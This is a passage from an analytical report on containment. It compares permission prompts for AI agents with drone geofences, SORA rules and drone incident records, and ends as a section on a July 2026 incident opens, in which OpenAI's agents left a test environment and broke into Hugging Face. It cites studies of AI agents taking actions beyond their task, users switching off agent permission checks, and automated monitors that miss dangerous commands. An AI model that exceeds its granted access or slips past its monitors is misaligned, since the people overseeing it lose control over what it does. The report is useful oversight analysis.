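In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of these, so nearly three per person went ahead.

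Fatigue can hardly explain this result, because people saw 18 prompts at most. In this group, 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21 percent approved a public post about the trip. They seem to have paid more attention to whether an action looked helpful or harmful than to whether they had asked for it. Nothing real was at stake, and some may have welcomed the extra help.

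Another group in Yan's study could set standing rules in advance, which ought to reduce the burden. But they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40 percent of excess actions.

Programmers face far more permission prompts than Yan's participants did. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. About 48 percent of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 21 percent approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

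People seem to behave less cautiously than these self-reports suggest. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the study to support replacing the prompts with its own automated check. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, so developers guarding real data may do better. But Claude Code users now approve 97 percent of prompts, up from the 93 percent Anthropic reported earlier.

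Other users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, which counts as circumvention if the owner meant the checks to apply. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of damage or misuse and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action.

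Anthropic's automated check, a separate model that reviews each action, blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the same study. Adding the human testers would have raised this only to 89.6 percent, because they refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the check missed 17 percent. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

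Even a check that catches 89 percent of dangerous actions is far less reliable than withholding the permission from the account. If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a year and the check has an independent 0.89 probability of catching each, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.89^10, or about 31 percent. With human testers, who catch 13.6 percent, the chance is practically zero. If the account lacks the relevant permission, all ten attempts fail unless the agent finds another credential.

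Approval may work better for rare and important decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, although they may reject a plan for reasons other than safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and argues that a reviewer who sees five requests a day will read them more carefully than one who sees 500. It supports this with modelling rather than tests on people.

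An agent makes fewer permission requests if it can act freely inside a sandbox and must ask only when it needs something outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent, though it is safe only if the owner has configured the sandbox correctly. Here isolation makes access control more effective, an interaction that would not show up in separate studies of the two.

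The remaining prompts still need to contain enough information, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action itself may not include what a person needs to know. In the shop example, the prompt would show a request to delete a database at a certain address. An engineer who knew that the agent was rebuilding the test data would probably approve it unless the prompt also showed that the address belonged to production.

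## How a physical geofence works and what it is required to achieve

A geofence is harder to enforce than an account permission, which a service can enforce by returning an error, because the machine it confines is already moving. The quarry drone cannot stop instantly, so the fence has to act before the drone reaches the edge. Throughout the flight, the drone repeatedly estimates its position, compares it with a map, applies a rule and acts. The errors and delays in this loop determine how early the fence has to act.

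### The control loop

A drone finds its position mainly by satellite. Its receiver uses signals from several satellites to calculate its distance from each, then uses those distances to calculate its location. Many drones also have motion sensors, which track movement between satellite readings, and a barometer for height. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) explains that reflected signals or too few satellites in range make the position imprecise, and that the error accumulates if imprecise readings continue. A high rock face could cause both problems. One safeguard is to compare the receiver's velocity reading with a velocity calculated from the motion sensors.

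Small details of installation, such as where the antennas are mounted, also affect position accuracy. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes NASA tests in which engineers moved the satellite antennas from a tray under the drone to its upper deck. It reports that the move reduced position error by about 500 percent. An error can't fall by more than 100 percent, but the figure suggests that the error was several times larger with the antennas underneath.

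The software then compares the position with the stored boundary, usually a polygon. A common method is to draw an imaginary line from the drone to a distant point and count how many edges it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. Awkward shapes can cause mistakes, such as when the line passes exactly through a corner.

A geofence can fail even when its calculations are correct, if its map is wrong. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) notes that existing fences depend on how well the drawn boundary matches the real site. A circle around an L-shaped quarry would include land that belongs to someone else, and even a careful outline becomes outdated when the quarry expands.

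Next, a rule determines what to do, and someone must have set that rule beforehand. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a test in which a drone hit a geofence with no action set. The drone switched to a mode that leaves the throttle to the pilot, who had accidentally set the throttle just above neutral.

A geofence rule can also have stages. In an example from *DesCert* (2022), which deals with designing software for certification, a drone that breaches its fence has five seconds to return to a safe position. If it fails, it lands and reports where. A drone that keeps going at 15 metres per second could travel up to 75 metres past the fence in those five seconds.

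Finally, the drone acts. Stopping in mid-air or turning back requires working motors, a working autopilot and a good position estimate. Landing can work without a position estimate, but the wind may carry the drone sideways as it descends. Cutting the motors needs little more than a switch, so it still works when almost everything else has failed, but the drone then falls while still moving forward.

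### How much room a fence needs

Suppose the quarry drone flies straight at the boundary at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its position may be wrong by 5 metres, the system takes 1 second to respond, and the drone can then brake at 4 metres per second squared. The fence must act at this distance from the edge:

margin = position error + speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

= 5 + 15 × 1 + 15² / (2 × 4) ≈ 5 + 15 + 28 = 48 m

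The last term is the braking distance. The drone takes 3.75 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 7.5 metres per second. Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, doubling the speed to 30 metres per second would roughly triple the whole margin, to 148 metres.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) gives a similar sum for a multirotor drone flying at 10 metres per second. It allows 3 metres for satellite positioning error, 3 for error in holding position, 1 for map error, 10 for a one-second reaction and 5.1 for braking, or 22.1 metres in all. The braking figure assumes that the drone tilts back by 45 degrees, which slows it more than twice as hard as the quarry drone. A sample manual in the same guidance gives 34.5 metres for a drone with the same speed and a better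 receiver, although the formula yields 19.6. That mistake adds extra margin, but one in the other direction would leave the fence too close to the edge.

Cutting the motors at a height of 100 metres takes more room than braking. Without air resistance, the drone would fall for √(2 × 100 / 9.81), or about 4.5 seconds, and keep its forward speed of 15 metres per second, so it would land about 68 metres further on. With the same position error and delay as before, the motors would have to stop 88 metres from the edge. Below about 17 metres, the drone would travel less far forward by falling than by braking.

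An aeroplane is harder to stop because it can glide. In EASA's example, an aircraft about 150 metres up that glides 20 metres for each metre it descends would travel almost 3 kilometres after its power went off. If the control surfaces are also set so that it cannot glide, EASA allows a buffer of only 151 metres.

These margins take up much of the site. If the quarry is 300 metres square and the drone must never land outside it, the 48-metre margin leaves 46 percent of the area for normal flight, and the 88-metre margin leaves only 17 percent. The operator can regain space by flying low and slowly. Flying at 5 metres per second and a height of 30 metres would reduce the motor-cut margin to about 22 metres and leave 72 percent. The loss of flying space also gives operators a reason to set their margins too small.

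### Fences that warn, fences that prevent and NASA's Safeguard

EASA has separate names for several functions that people commonly call geofencing. Geo-awareness detects a likely breach of airspace limits and alerts the pilot. Geo-caging helps the pilot keep the drone inside a volume of airspace, and geo-fencing automatically keeps the drone out of one.

A warning works only if the pilot notices it, understands it and still has a radio link to the drone. A fence that prevents a breach can act without the pilot, but it may also block a legitimate flight, such as a rescue. In several markets, the drone maker DJI has moved from preventing flights to warning pilots.

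A geofence that prevents breaches can still fail along with the machine it controls. Young, Dill and colleagues point out in *SAFEGUARD* that commercial drones typically run their geofence on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, so if that software freezes, the drone may lose both. Most geofences also rely on satellites alone to locate the drone, so jamming or blocked signals can disable them.

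Safeguard, which Young and colleagues developed at NASA, is a separate device with its own positioning and its own connection to a mechanism that ends the flight. It applies an old engineering idea, in which a very simple system limits a complex one that is too difficult to certify. Safeguard only has to detect whether the drone is about to leave the permitted area, however the autopilot chose its route, so it could also confine a drone whose route came from an AI model.

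The operator draws a hard boundary that the drone must never cross. Safeguard calculates how far the drone could travel if its flight were ended now, and places a terminate boundary that far inside the hard one and a warning boundary further in. The terminate and warning boundaries move during the flight because a faster drone needs more room. When the drone reaches the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can stop the drone or turn it back. If the drone still reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard bypasses the autopilot and ends the flight, for example by releasing a parachute or cutting the motors.

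The developers used two different methods to test whether the drone was inside the polygon, and used mathematical proof to find shapes that might cause errors in either method. They also wrote the software to a NASA standard for mission-critical uncrewed spaceflight. They added a second positioning system that used small radio transmitters on the ground, to avoid relying on satellites.

The version that Geuther and colleagues tested instead used two sources of satellite data and ended the flight if either failed or if they disagreed too much. This catches a broken receiver but could miss interference that shifts both readings in the same way. A faulty receiver can also bring down a drone that is well inside its boundary, so the design is reasonable over an empty field but a poor choice over a crowd.

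NASA has kept this separation in later work. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of a system for urban drones that assesses risk in flight and runs independently of the autopilot. It can carry out an emergency plan automatically or through the pilot.

### What European regulators require

SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, is a method for assessing drone flights that are too risky for the general rules but do not need the full certification of an airliner. JARUS, an international group of regulators, wrote it. EASA adopted the current version, 2.5, in September 2025, and its *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* have included it since their June 2026 revision.

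SORA divides the space around a flight into zones. Normal flight takes place in the flight geography. A contingency volume surrounds it, where the pilot or the drone must try to recover. The two together form the operational volume. A drone that leaves the operational volume should come down within the ground risk buffer surrounding it. In the quarry, the 48 metres for braking would belong to the contingency volume and the 68 metres of falling to the buffer.

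The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer and is where a drone might crash if it flies off out of control. It extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at full speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. The quarry drone could cover 2.7 kilometres in that time, so its adjacent area extends the minimum 5 kilometres.

The required strength of containment depends largely on the people in this area. SORA has six assurance levels, which grade how confident the regulator must be that a flight will stay under control. For a drone up to 1 metre across at either of the two lowest levels, low containment is enough if the area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and no crowd of 40,000 or more gathers within a kilometre of the flight. A crowd of over 400,000 within that distance would require high containment. Drones at higher assurance levels often need weaker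 containment because their operators have already had to show that they rarely lose control.

The table gives the requirements for drones without a tether.

| Requirement | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the operational volume | No probable single failure may take the drone out, or fewer than 1 exit per 1,000 flight hours | Same as low | No remote single failure may take it out, or fewer than 1 exit per 10,000 flight hours |
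| After an exit | End the flight immediately | Same | Same |
| Width of the ground risk buffer | Normally at least the maximum height of the operational volume | Must also allow for probable failures, weather, delays and how the drone behaves when its flight ends | Same as medium |
| Staying in the buffer | No separate rule | No single failure may take the drone out | Same as medium |
| Proof | Declaration, with a design appraisal and tests of how the flight ends | Supporting evidence, including flight tests or validated simulation | EASA verifies the design and the national authority validates the rest |

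Engineers expect a probable failure to happen at least once in the life of a single drone. For example, a motor controller that usually burns out once before the drone is retired would be a probable failure, so even low containment must keep the drone inside the boundary when that happens. A remote failure is unlikely in the life of any one drone but may occur several times across all drones of that type.

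Low and medium containment allow the same rate of exits from the operational volume, but medium containment also requires that no single failure can carry the drone past the buffer. EASA suggests achieving this with an independent system that ends the flight, a second emergency control system, or a tether. Software or electronics whose design errors could directly send the drone past the buffer must also be developed to a recognised standard.

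That last rule covers part of a gap in the others. EASA does not count an error as a failure, even though an error may cause one. If an operator enters the wrong quarry outline, nothing in the drone has failed, and the geofence will enforce the wrong boundary. The single-failure rules offer little protection against this mistake, though other parts of SORA deal with procedures and training.

The permitted rates are also fairly high for a large fleet. A company whose drones fly 50,000 hours a year could have almost 50 exits a year under the low or medium limit and almost 5 under the high one. SORA's overall target is much stricter, at fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. A fleet can meet both limits because most drones that leave their area hit nobody.

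Operators can usually show compliance without measuring a rate. For low containment, the drone's designer may briefly explain in writing, with diagrams, why no probable single failure would let the drone out. The designer also tests the equipment that ends the flight, and the operator tests the emergency procedure. For medium containment, the operator may use a drone whose designer has formally declared compliance with an EASA method. For high containment, the operator should use a drone with a design verification report from EASA.

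Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) sets the same numerical limits, but under its *COR* it assesses the evidence even for low containment. In the EU, the operator's declaration may be enough at that level unless the national authority asks to see the evidence behind it.

### What flight tests have measured

By the rule of three, a designer would need about 3,000 flight hours without an exit to show a rate below one in 1,000 hours, and 30,000 hours for one in 10,000. EASA uses the same rule elsewhere in SORA. It lets designers use 30, 300 or 3,000 failure-free hours as evidence of a drone's reliability for the three lowest assurance levels, but considers this approach not feasible for higher levels.

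Published geofence tests are far shorter. Young and colleagues flew a drone back and forth across the boundary of a rectangular area at a NASA site, with Safeguard monitoring the flight but unable to intervene. They found no false alarms and no missed detections, but they don't report the number of crossings, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

In another test, the team sent a drone at 8 metres per second along a 200-metre stretch of road towards a no-fly zone over a junction. Safeguard's warning made the drone back away three times. When the team simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warnings, Safeguard's second signal made the drone land before it reached the zone. However, a controlled landing needs working flight controls, which a real autopilot failure might disable.

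Geuther and colleagues ran tests that were closer to a real emergency, with 48 flights totalling 4 hours in the air. In eight rehearsals of the cut-off, Safeguard's signal lit a lamp or cut a dummy wire. In two further flights, it fired a small explosive cutter that severed the power to the motors, and both drones landed inside the boundary.

One of those two flights went wrong before it reached the planned test. When the operator switched to automatic control, the drone surged upwards, began an emergency landing and drifted towards the boundary in a wind of about 8 knots. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the power first. This was a more convincing demonstration than the planned test because the fault was real.

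The simple calculation underestimated how far both drones would travel after losing power. From their height and speed, they should have gone about 11 and 12 metres, but they went 6.1 and 3.1 metres further because of the wind and perhaps some lift from propellers that were still turning. The estimates were too short even though they ignored air resistance, which slows a falling drone, so the quarry drone's 68 metres would need a similar allowance. Safeguard's settings also underestimated the fall in the flight with the unplanned fault. The device adds further allowances, including one for position error, and the drone still came down inside the boundary.

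With two successes in two attempts, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 78 percent. Counting the eight rehearsals as successes lowers it to 26 percent. The tests are good evidence that the design can work, and they found errors that a calculation alone would have missed. But there were far too few of them to show that the design meets even SORA's lowest numerical limit.

The largest campaign was a European project on commercially available geofences. SESAR JU's *Avoiding no-fly zines in busy low-level airspace* reports 280 test flights over a year in France, Germany and Latvia, on missions that included farming, inspections and deliveries. The project also considered weak satellite positioning and lost communications. Even if every flight had been flawless, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 percent per flight, or about one failure in 50 hours for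 half-hour flights.

For now, confidence in a geofence rests mainly on engineering arguments about which failures could defeat it. These arguments can be sound, but only if the designer has thought of every important failure.

### Driverless cars and the operational design domain

A driverless car's boundary can include types of road, speed, time of day, weather and traffic, as well as a permitted area. SAE International, the engineering organisation that defines the widely used levels of driving automation, calls this boundary the operational design domain, meaning the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to drive. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city with speed limits up to 70 km/h, by day or night, but not in snow or dense fog.

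A self-driving car's geographic limit works much like a drone's geofence. The car estimates its position and plans only routes that stay inside the area. Weather limits are harder to enforce because no map shows exactly where fog begins. The car has to judge the fog with cameras and other sensors, which the fog may impair. The makers also need a measurable limit, such as how far the sensors can reliably detect an obstacle, because "dense fog" is too vague for software to check.

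A self-driving car, unlike a drone, can leave its operating domain without moving, for example if snow starts to fall, so turning back may not help. If a person is ready to drive, the system can ask them to take over. A car without a driver must bring itself to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, perhaps by pulling over or stopping in its lane. But a car stopped on a fast road in fog endangers the vehicles behind it.

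The same margin calculation applies here, with visibility in place of distance to a fence. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 75 metres to stop. If fog cuts the reliable range of its sensors to 60 metres, the car cannot stop in time for an obstacle it first detects at that distance. Slowing to about 22 metres per second (80 km/h) would bring the stopping distance within sensor range, provided the car detects the loss of visibility in time.

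SAE's definition is part of a system for classifying automation, so unlike SORA it sets no limit on how often a car may leave its domain and has no rule on single failures. Two cars with the same defined domain may therefore differ greatly in how reliably they stay inside it.

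## Records of geofence failure and circumvention

Accident reports, court papers and radio data describe many drones that flew where they should not have. Sometimes the drone's position estimate was wrong. In other cases the geofence was in the wrong place or missing from the map, or a person had overridden it. These records show fairly well how geofences fail, but they rarely show how often, because they seldom include the flights that stayed within bounds.

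### Drones that misjudged their position

On 29 March 2025, one drone in a display of 540 over Durham, in northern England, climbed away from the others. It reached 196 metres, outside its geofence, and its motors cut out automatically. The swarm was flying in an area about 50 metres across, and the operator had cleared a further 60 metres on every side. The drone landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the cleared area. It hurt nobody, but *Uvify IFO* (2025), a report from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, classes the event as a serious incident.

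The operator, the drone's maker and the developers of its control software agreed that vertical vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimates of its position and height. The drone calculated that it was sinking, so it added thrust and climbed. A geofence that relies on the same estimates will also place the drone too low and act too late. The AAIB doesn't give the Durham geofence's height limit or explain what triggered the cut-off, so it is unclear how late it acted.

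The climb probably also made the cleared area too small. By SORA's rule for low containment, a 60-metre buffer would be wide enough for flights up to 60 metres high. Without air resistance, a drone takes 3.5 seconds to fall from that height but 6.3 seconds from 196 metres, so it has almost twice as long to travel sideways. One fault can therefore defeat both the fence and the buffer meant to cover the fence's failure. The operator decided to enlarge the cleared area until it had inspected the motors on all its drones and worked out a software fix with the manufacturers.

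A navigation fault also caused a test drone to leave its geofence on Salisbury Plain, a military training area, on 11 December 2025. According to the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), the operator was testing its own visual navigation module, which was supposed to switch to another navigation source, such as GPS, when necessary. The module failed, and because it also controlled the switch, the drone never changed to another source. The crew could not regain control of the drone's navigation, so they checked that it had not strayed over a populated area and ended the flight. The drone fell vertically, broke up and was beyond economic repair.

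The drone on Salisbury Plain had a backup position source, but a single fault disabled both the main source and the means of switching to the backup. The operator has since added fallback logic to the flight control system and a clear alert for bad position data. NASA's Safeguard device goes further by keeping its own positioning separate from the autopilot's. On Salisbury Plain, the last protection was a person with a working command to end the flight. That person sensibly checked the ground before using it, but the drone remained outside its geofence during the check.

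The AAIB's *Uvify Ifo* (2024) covers a training flight near Bath on 16 May 2023 that used the same model of drone as at Durham. Several drones in the swarm of 638 flew out of formation while returning to land, and did so again after the pilot had stopped and regrouped them. *Collision during swarming*, from CHIRP, a British scheme for sharing safety lessons, notes that some drones' arms broke but all the drones stayed inside the geofence.

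The two swarms had a combined 1,178 drones and one geofence exit. Nobody can compute an exit rate from these reports, because investigators wrote about the flights only after something had gone wrong.

Outside interference can cause similar errors. Jamming drowns out satellite signals, while spoofing imitates them so that a working receiver calculates a false position. Jamming is easier for a fence to handle because the drone can detect the loss of signal and land. A spoofed drone may not detect the error, much like the one at Durham. The Durham and Salisbury Plain reports both attribute the errors to onboard faults, not interference.

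### Fences in the wrong place

On 21 December 2024, drones from a swarm of about 500 collided and fell during a show over a lake in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a child. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes several mistakes in the preparations. The crew had not sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths. The show's position was also off by 7 degrees, which put the geofence too close to the audience, and the geofence setting was 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre.

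A seven-degree rotation shifts a fence by about 12 metres at a distance of 100 metres from the centre of rotation. The preliminary report does not establish whether the drone that hit the child crossed the fence, and the mid-air collisions seem to have been the more immediate problem.

The Orlando crew was short of time. Some drones did not accept the launch data, and the crew got all 500 onto the network only about five minutes before the show. After the collisions, the pilot let the remaining drones finish their routine, judging this safer than pausing the show and recovering them. The company has since proposed allowing more time on site and having a senior pilot verify each step by phone or in person before each show.

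Individual pilots make similar mistakes. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) collects 50 voluntary accounts from drone operators and the crews of ordinary aircraft. One drone pilot flew above the authorised height because the controller displayed it in the wrong units. Another relied on an app that gave a different maximum height from the authorisation. A third did not know that the airspace was controlled while the airport's tower was operating, so a correct map of that area would have needed to include the tower's hours as well as the airspace boundary.

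Maps go out of date fastest when the authorities close airspace at short notice. On 24 July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a notice of temporary flight restrictions around Indianapolis for a VIP visit. The notice corrected the times in an earlier one and came less than two hours before the first closure. A map that a drone had downloaded that morning might have shown the wrong times, or no restriction at all.

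Researchers happened to be monitoring drones in the city. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), by a university alliance that does research for the FAA, reports that two drones flew inside one of the closed areas while the restriction was in force. The researchers suspect that one belonged to the police but were less comfortable about the other, which was badly placed for watching over the visit. Both were DJI models, and DJI's software still blocked flights into some restricted areas at the time. It isn't known whether the software's map included this closure or whether the pilots had permission to override the block.

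The same receivers recorded a drone hitting an 811-foot office tower in Indianapolis in February 2024. The drone was in an emergency mode and probably flying back to its pilot automatically, although ASSURE could not determine the cause. Flying home is also a common response to a geofence breach, and it is safe only if the drone can detect the obstacles on the way or has them on its map.

### The Los Angeles collision

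On 9 January 2025, a drone collided with a Canadian aircraft fighting the Palisades Fire near Los Angeles. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the pilot admitted that he launched the drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage, flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it. The collision left a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the aircraft's left wing. The two crew members landed safely.

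The damage kept the aircraft out of service for four days. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that a judge sentenced the drone pilot to two weeks in prison and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution. The restitution covered the repairs and the rent Los Angeles County paid for the aircraft while it could not use it.

In a statement quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025), the pilot's lawyers partly blamed his reliance on DJI's geofencing "and the failure of that feature". Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor the report of the sentencing contains a finding on whether the geofencing failed. The lawyers were seeking a lenient sentence, so their statement is weak evidence that the software malfunctioned.

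Published accounts disagree about whether the collision happened in restricted airspace. The U.S. Forest Service states that the drone was violating a temporary flight restriction. But Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, an article for the American pilots' association AOPA, writes that the aircraft's path that day seems to have stayed clear of the restricted areas, in which case the geofence may have been irrelevant. The Forest Service's version looks more reliable, because Moore dates the collision to 8 January, a day early, and may therefore have checked the wrong day's flight path.

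Even if the drone was inside a restricted area, it could have kept flying for several reasons. DJI's map may not have included the restriction, or the drone may not have downloaded the latest version. The pilot may have dismissed a warning or unlocked the area, or the software may have failed, as his lawyers said. The drone's flight records could probably narrow this down, but the public accounts do not cover them. The case is therefore poor evidence about geofences, though it is good evidence of the harm a drone can do to a firefighting effort.

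A geofence may make pilots less careful. On 4 September 2025, a man flew a drone near a federal building in Portland, Oregon. His lawyer, Haub (2025), told the court in *Sentencing Letter* that his client believed the Chinese-made drone would not operate in a restricted area. The restriction had been in place for almost three weeks, so late notice does not explain the flight. Haub doesn't name the drone's maker, but if it was DJI, the pilot was relying on a barrier that the company had removed in January.

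Both explanations come from defence lawyers. A pilot whose account is in NASA's collection had a less obvious motive to make excuses, though police had also questioned the pilot. This hobbyist unlocked the manufacturer's geofence near an airport and assumed that the flight needed no other permission, but it also needed FAA authorisation, which the pilot did not have.

### DJI's change from barriers to warnings

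DJI, the world's leading maker of small drones, introduced its no-fly zones in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for consumer drones and no regulator had required them. *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) describes a major update two years later that added live data on temporary restrictions, such as those around forest fires, and let users with verified accounts unlock some areas for legitimate work. A US senator proposed making geofencing compulsory on every drone sold in the country, but the bill stalled.

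DJI began replacing these barriers with warnings in the European Union in 2024 and did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025. The US change came four days after the Los Angeles collision, so it cannot have contributed to that accident. In most DJI drones, the former no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones" based on FAA data. A pilot who approaches one now gets an alert in the app and can continue flying.

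DJI gave several reasons. It said aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and, after more than a decade, had still not made geofencing mandatory. They had preferred training, automated flight approvals and Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and location. Pilots with an instant FAA approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request, which could delay rescue work. DJI's old zones around airports also followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map.

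The timing made some people suspicious. Moore points out that the announcement came ten days after the US Department of Commerce took a first step towards a possible ban on DJI's drones. DJI denied any political motive and said it had planned the change months earlier.

DJI also argues that its system was always an educational tool and never an enforcement one. This is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement, which Leswing quotes, that a drone would "by default, not fly into or take off in" sensitive locations. Some users could unlock the restriction, but it remained a barrier for everyone else.

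The dispute is about which pilots the fence used to stop. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of public policy, told a television station that someone with bad intentions would have disabled it anyway, Gizmodo reports. A former member of a counter-drone team, writing in Commercial UAV News, agrees that pilots could unlock or bypass the fence, but found it useful. On dozens of occasions, the team watched drones and controllers in a protected area being switched off and on again by pilots who could not work out why the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot before the drone took off.

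These pilots were mostly confused or careless, so Welsh's argument does not apply to them. The fence was easy to defeat, but it was still useful because it delayed people who had not planned to get around it. The same writer expects more flights in restricted airspace now that the delay is gone, and doubts that Remote ID can make up for it, since many older drones do not broadcast the signal.

Warnings can also stop a careful pilot. One hobbyist in NASA's collection landed as soon as the app displayed a warning. Another, flying a DJI Mavic 3 in October 2025, was alerted to an enhanced warning zone while the drone was moving backwards with its camera facing forwards. The pilot stopped the manoeuvre and left the zone, but the drone had already passed over a restricted site and a prison. The pilot's usual airspace app had been retired, and the aviation chart the pilot consulted instead did not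 mark the site. A barrier might have stopped the drone at the edge, if the old map had included the site.

NASA warns that voluntary reports give only a minimum for how often a problem occurs, because some pilots never report and others have not heard of the scheme. A rise in such reports after January 2025 would therefore not prove that the change had caused more incursions.

Nobody has published a convincing before-and-after comparison. DJI says the European change brought "no evidence of increased risk" but gives no figures, so readers cannot tell whether anyone looked for such evidence. ASSURE predicts more incursions in the United States, but it stopped collecting data in November 2024, two months before the change there, so its figures are useful only as a baseline.

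### What radio receivers recorded before the change

From November 2023 to November 2024, seven receivers picked up drones' Remote ID signals at five sites, four in Indiana and one in Florida, and recorded the height of 6,037 flights. In 1,354 flights (22 percent), the drone went above 400 feet, the usual legal limit in the United States. Drones spent a smaller share of their time above the limit, with about 14 percent of all position messages coming from there.

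Some of those flights were legal, because commercial pilots may fly higher near a tall structure and some operators have special permission. The measurements are also imprecise. The federal standard allows Remote ID heights to be wrong by up to 150 feet, and the researchers had to assume that each drone took off from ground level. Counting only flights that peaked above 550 feet, to allow for the largest permitted error, halves the figure but still leaves 668 flights, or 11 percent.

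Drone altitude limits are lower near airports. The FAA publishes a map that divides the surrounding airspace into squares, each with a maximum height at which it may approve commercial drone flights without further safety analysis. The table shows how flights near three airfields compared with these limits.

| Airfield | Flights recorded | Flights above the map's ceiling | Position messages from above the ceiling | Flights matched to an automated approval |
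|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 218 (53%) | 72% | 19% |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 161 (48%) | 89% | 53% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 99 (26%) | 38% | 32% |

Of the 1,120 flights, 478 (43 percent) went above the map's ceiling. Some of these may have been legal, because operators can obtain other kinds of permission that do not appear in the automated system, and the researchers could not see those records. At Daytona Beach, for example, a drone regularly surveyed a building site beside the airfield, probably with such a permission.

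The figures do show that official sighting reports capture little of the drone activity. People reported 28 drone sightings to the FAA around these three airfields over about ten years, while the receivers recorded 17 times as many flights above the ceiling in roughly one year. If sighting reports doubled after DJI's change, the increase could easily be due to more people watching for drones.

The receivers also missed many drones, because they could detect only those that broadcast Remote ID. Two-thirds of the messages came from within a mile. In April 2025, about half of commercial drone registrations and 31 percent of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment. A pilot who wants to avoid detection is probably less likely to broadcast, so the worst offenders may be missing from the data. ASSURE chose sites based on access rather than at random, and it warns against applying the results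 to the whole country.

The figures also do not give a failure rate for geofences. DJI made between 86 and 94 percent of the drones active in most months, and its barriers were still in place, but many of the flights above the FAA's ceilings may never have reached one, because DJI's old zones, as the company concedes, did not match the FAA's map. A pilot may also have unlocked a zone legitimately. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know where the barriers were, which drones had unlocked them and how often a drone reached one that was still active. DJI must have records of the unlocking licences it issued, but its explanation of the change does not include the number.

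DJI's app enforces a default maximum height of 500 metres, or about 1,640 feet, and the effect is visible in the report's chart of maximum heights. Each 50-foot band between 1,400 and 1,600 feet contains about ten flights, but the band from 1,600 to 1,650 feet contains 51, and only one flight went higher. On many of those 51 flights, the drone had evidently climbed until the software stopped it.

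More than a fifth of flights exceeded the legal limit of 400 feet, which relied mainly on pilots to comply, while almost none exceeded the height at which software intervened. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's effect, because few pilots have any reason to fly that high. ASSURE also notes that programs for switching off the manufacturer's height limits circulate online, so a determined pilot can remove this one too. The receiver data cannot be used to count pilots who removed the limit and then flew below it or stopped broadcasting.

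Repeating the study at the same sites could test the predictions about DJI's change, and the researchers plan a follow-up project. If each flight were independent, another 1,120 flights near the three airfields would give them a good chance of detecting a rise of about six percentage points in the share of flights above the map's ceiling. But a single operator surveying a building site can account for many flights, so they would need a larger sample or a bigger change. They would also have to separate the effect of DJI's decision from other changes over the same period, including the growing number of drones that broadcast Remote ID.

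## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the value of layered boundaries

European drone rules for medium containment require that no single failure can carry the drone past its buffer. OpenAI's test environment also had more than one boundary, yet in July 2026 its agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the boundaries in enough detail to explain why they gave less protection than might be expected from their number.

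### The intended design

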